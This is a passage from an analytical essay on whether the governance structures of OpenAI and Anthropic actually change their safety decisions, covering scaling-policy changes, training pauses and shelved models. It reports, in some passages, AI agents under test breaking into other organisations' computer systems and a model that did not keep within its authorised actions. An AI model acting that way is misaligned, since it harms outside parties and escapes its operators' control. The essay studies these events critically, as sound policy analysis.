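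Under Anthropic's rule, Claude may help an officer choose a target but may not fire the weapon. The company's leaders set that limit. Its charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity, but a director could cite that purpose to support a much stricter rule, or a looser one on the grounds that democracies need strong armies.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company decides what protection a model needs as it becomes more capable. Until a rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

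The old pledge committed the company to the kind of sacrifice an ordinary company would refuse. Neither the trust nor the public benefit purpose kept it in place. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust when approving changes, so the trustees presumably knew about this one. They did not gain the power to elect a majority of the board until seven weeks later. No objection from them is public, and they may have agreed with the change.

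Anthropic had a serious argument for weakening its commitment to pause: if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might take the lead. The new policy also requires safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive, because a company preparing to sell shares has reason to withdraw public promises it might break. But the new policy removes the commitment when a rival is close behind, which is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing.

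Developers without guardians have also retreated from promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several companies that once banned military use of their technology had gradually reversed those bans. Anthropic was part of that trend despite its structure.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

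OpenAI went further in September after another incident. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved using tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses were expensive, since both companies had committed to paying for enormous amounts of computing power. But a developer whose agents have attacked another business risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws if it happens again, so it has commercial reasons to pause whether or not it has a charitable purpose. A car maker has similar reasons to stop its production line when it discovers that the brakes fail.

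*OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general opened an investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The commission could make the same demand of Meta, but California's attorney general has extra power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. If OpenAI paused partly because it feared the attorney general, its structure contributed to the pause, even if the Foundation's directors did nothing.

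Both companies announced the pauses as their own decisions. There is no public account of the Foundation's safety committee or Anthropic's trust ordering them. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which comes too late when a model does damage during testing. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, argues more broadly in an abstract reproduced on LexBlog that OpenAI's structure produces real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". For example, a merger or a change of mission needs the Foundation's written approval, but it is unclear whether a risky training run needs approval from anyone outside the company.

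### Models that developers held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release in late September because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by the week of Anthropic's listing. Customers therefore got a new model roughly two to seven weeks later than OpenAI had intended.

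OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about $50 billion, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, each month of delay cost about $420 million in revenue. But a model that exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because a company that asks an AI agent to tidy up its customer records doesn't want the agent to change its payroll.

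The Foundation's safety committee may have played a part, but this isn't documented. Kolter had testified months earlier, during Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. His testimony was short on detail, but it is still the best evidence that either company's guardian has changed the timing of a release.

An ordinary company can hold back a model when it finds a problem. Meta has no public purpose in its charter and no guardian, but Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied in the same remarks that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

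This doesn't show that Meta would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta's threshold might be lower or higher than OpenAI's, and neither company has published enough test results to compare them. Any developer may also prefer to blame safety for a delay that happened because the model wasn't good enough.

Some restraint came from the government, so it doesn't show that a company's structure makes it cautious. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

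Anthropic's first restriction on its Mythos model is harder to explain this way. In early April it released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was very good at finding security weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The government did not block its release to foreigners until 12 June, and lifted the block on 30 June. Anthropic seems to have given up sales before anyone forced it to. But it also avoided blame for anything criminals might have done with the model, and no public evidence connects the decision to the trust.

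### Decisions that favoured revenue

OpenAI's change of mind about advertising, however, suggests that the structure does not always change what a developer does. In 2024, Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertisements as a last resort. OpenAI announced personalised advertisements in January 2026, less than three months after its restructuring. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) uses the episode to argue that corporate ethics seldom "survive contact with quarterly earnings reports".

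On advertising, OpenAI gave up no revenue that an ordinary company would have taken. It could reply that ads pay for free access to ChatGPT, which spreads the benefits of AI to people who can't afford a subscription. That may be true, but Google and Meta could defend their advertising in the same way.

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses the company of dissolving four safety teams in about two years. The last was its Preparedness team, which the critics say OpenAI dissolved just before the Hugging Face attack. A dissolved team's work may continue if the company moves its staff to other groups. Still, the strongest version of OpenAI's structure didn't keep two of the four teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, together. OpenAI disbanded both in 2024, when the nonprofit still managed the business and the mission came first in every decision.

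The same critics object to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders own shares. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held stakes in Cerebras. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked for scrutiny of Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, which needs chips from any supplier that can provide them. Still, a charity is supposed to be especially careful about deals that could enrich its leaders, and nothing public shows that the Foundation resisted this one.

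### What the companies and their critics claim

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would control the pace at which it trained and released AI, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to the Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

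The promise is hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, under which a close rival is a reason not to pause. If a competitor is a month behind and a model needs three more months of testing, the promise implies Anthropic will wait, but the policy doesn't require it to. Shareholders would struggle to enforce the promise, because Anthropic can always say it had enough confidence. Its practical value is that journalists and employees can quote it later.

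Anthropic has also called for rules that would bind everyone. In June it said the world should build a way to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, a second part followed with proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken alone. OpenAI has let some outside evaluators work inside the company, after Anthropic committed to doing the same.

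Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, points out that a coordinated slowdown would also slow competitors while Anthropic was ahead. It argues more generally that acting on a mission is easy when doing so is also profitable. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere, and a slowdown would limit its own growth too. But Anthropic gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than it would by slowing down alone, so the call can't count as a sacrifice the company has made.

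The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless in an open statement. The National reports that they were worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. The signatories included Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

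Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible, because the index compares developers with each other, while the signatories were asking whether anyone should do this work so fast. The index's reviewers called the industry's efforts on the most extreme risks "entirely inadequate". A trust could make Anthropic more careful than Meta, and the signatories could still consider it reckless.

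Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* criticizes the structures more directly, calling them a successful form of "ethics-washing" that wins over regulators and the public without changing what companies do. The charge fits xAI best, since it dropped its benefit status without explanation. It fits Anthropic less well, because the company's refusal over autonomous weapons and its restriction on Mythos both required sacrifices. Whether Anthropic's structure had anything to do with either decision remains unproven.

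### Why the cause is hard to establish

A company's founders choose both its structure and its policies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned about its approach to safety. They would probably have been more cautious than most executives even if they had run an ordinary company.

Comparing developers that have a guardian with those that don't can be misleading. Suppose cautious founders start five AI developers and less cautious founders start another five. Four of the cautious founders' companies and one of the others set up a guardian, but the guardians have no effect. The cautious founders' companies each delay 80% of their dangerous models, and the others each delay 20%. The five companies with guardians will then delay 68% on average, and the five without will delay 32%. An outsider who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that guardians more than double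 the share of dangerous models delayed.

A researcher could try to separate the effect of a company's structure from that of its leaders by studying companies that changed structure but kept the same leaders. OpenAI is the best case, but its 2025 restructuring happened while its models were becoming much more capable and governments were paying closer attention, so its behaviour might have changed anyway. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status when it was only 14 months old, so there is little earlier conduct to compare with its later conduct. There are too few leading developers for other cases to average out these differences.

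The most useful evidence would be dated board minutes showing that executives wanted to release a model, the guardian or its directors objected because of the mission, and the company gave way at a known cost. Minutes could also show a guardian dropping an objection after hearing from investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such records. Kolter's account of the delayed releases became public only because Musk sued and witnesses had to testify under oath.

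Minutes would miss any plan that executives never proposed because they expected the guardian to reject it. A researcher would need earlier drafts and messages to find out whether a product team abandoned an idea for that reason. Former employees might know, and some could probably describe a decision without giving away technical secrets. Without such accounts, outsiders have to infer the guardians' influence from decisions that may be explained equally well by investors, regulators, customers or the founders' own beliefs.
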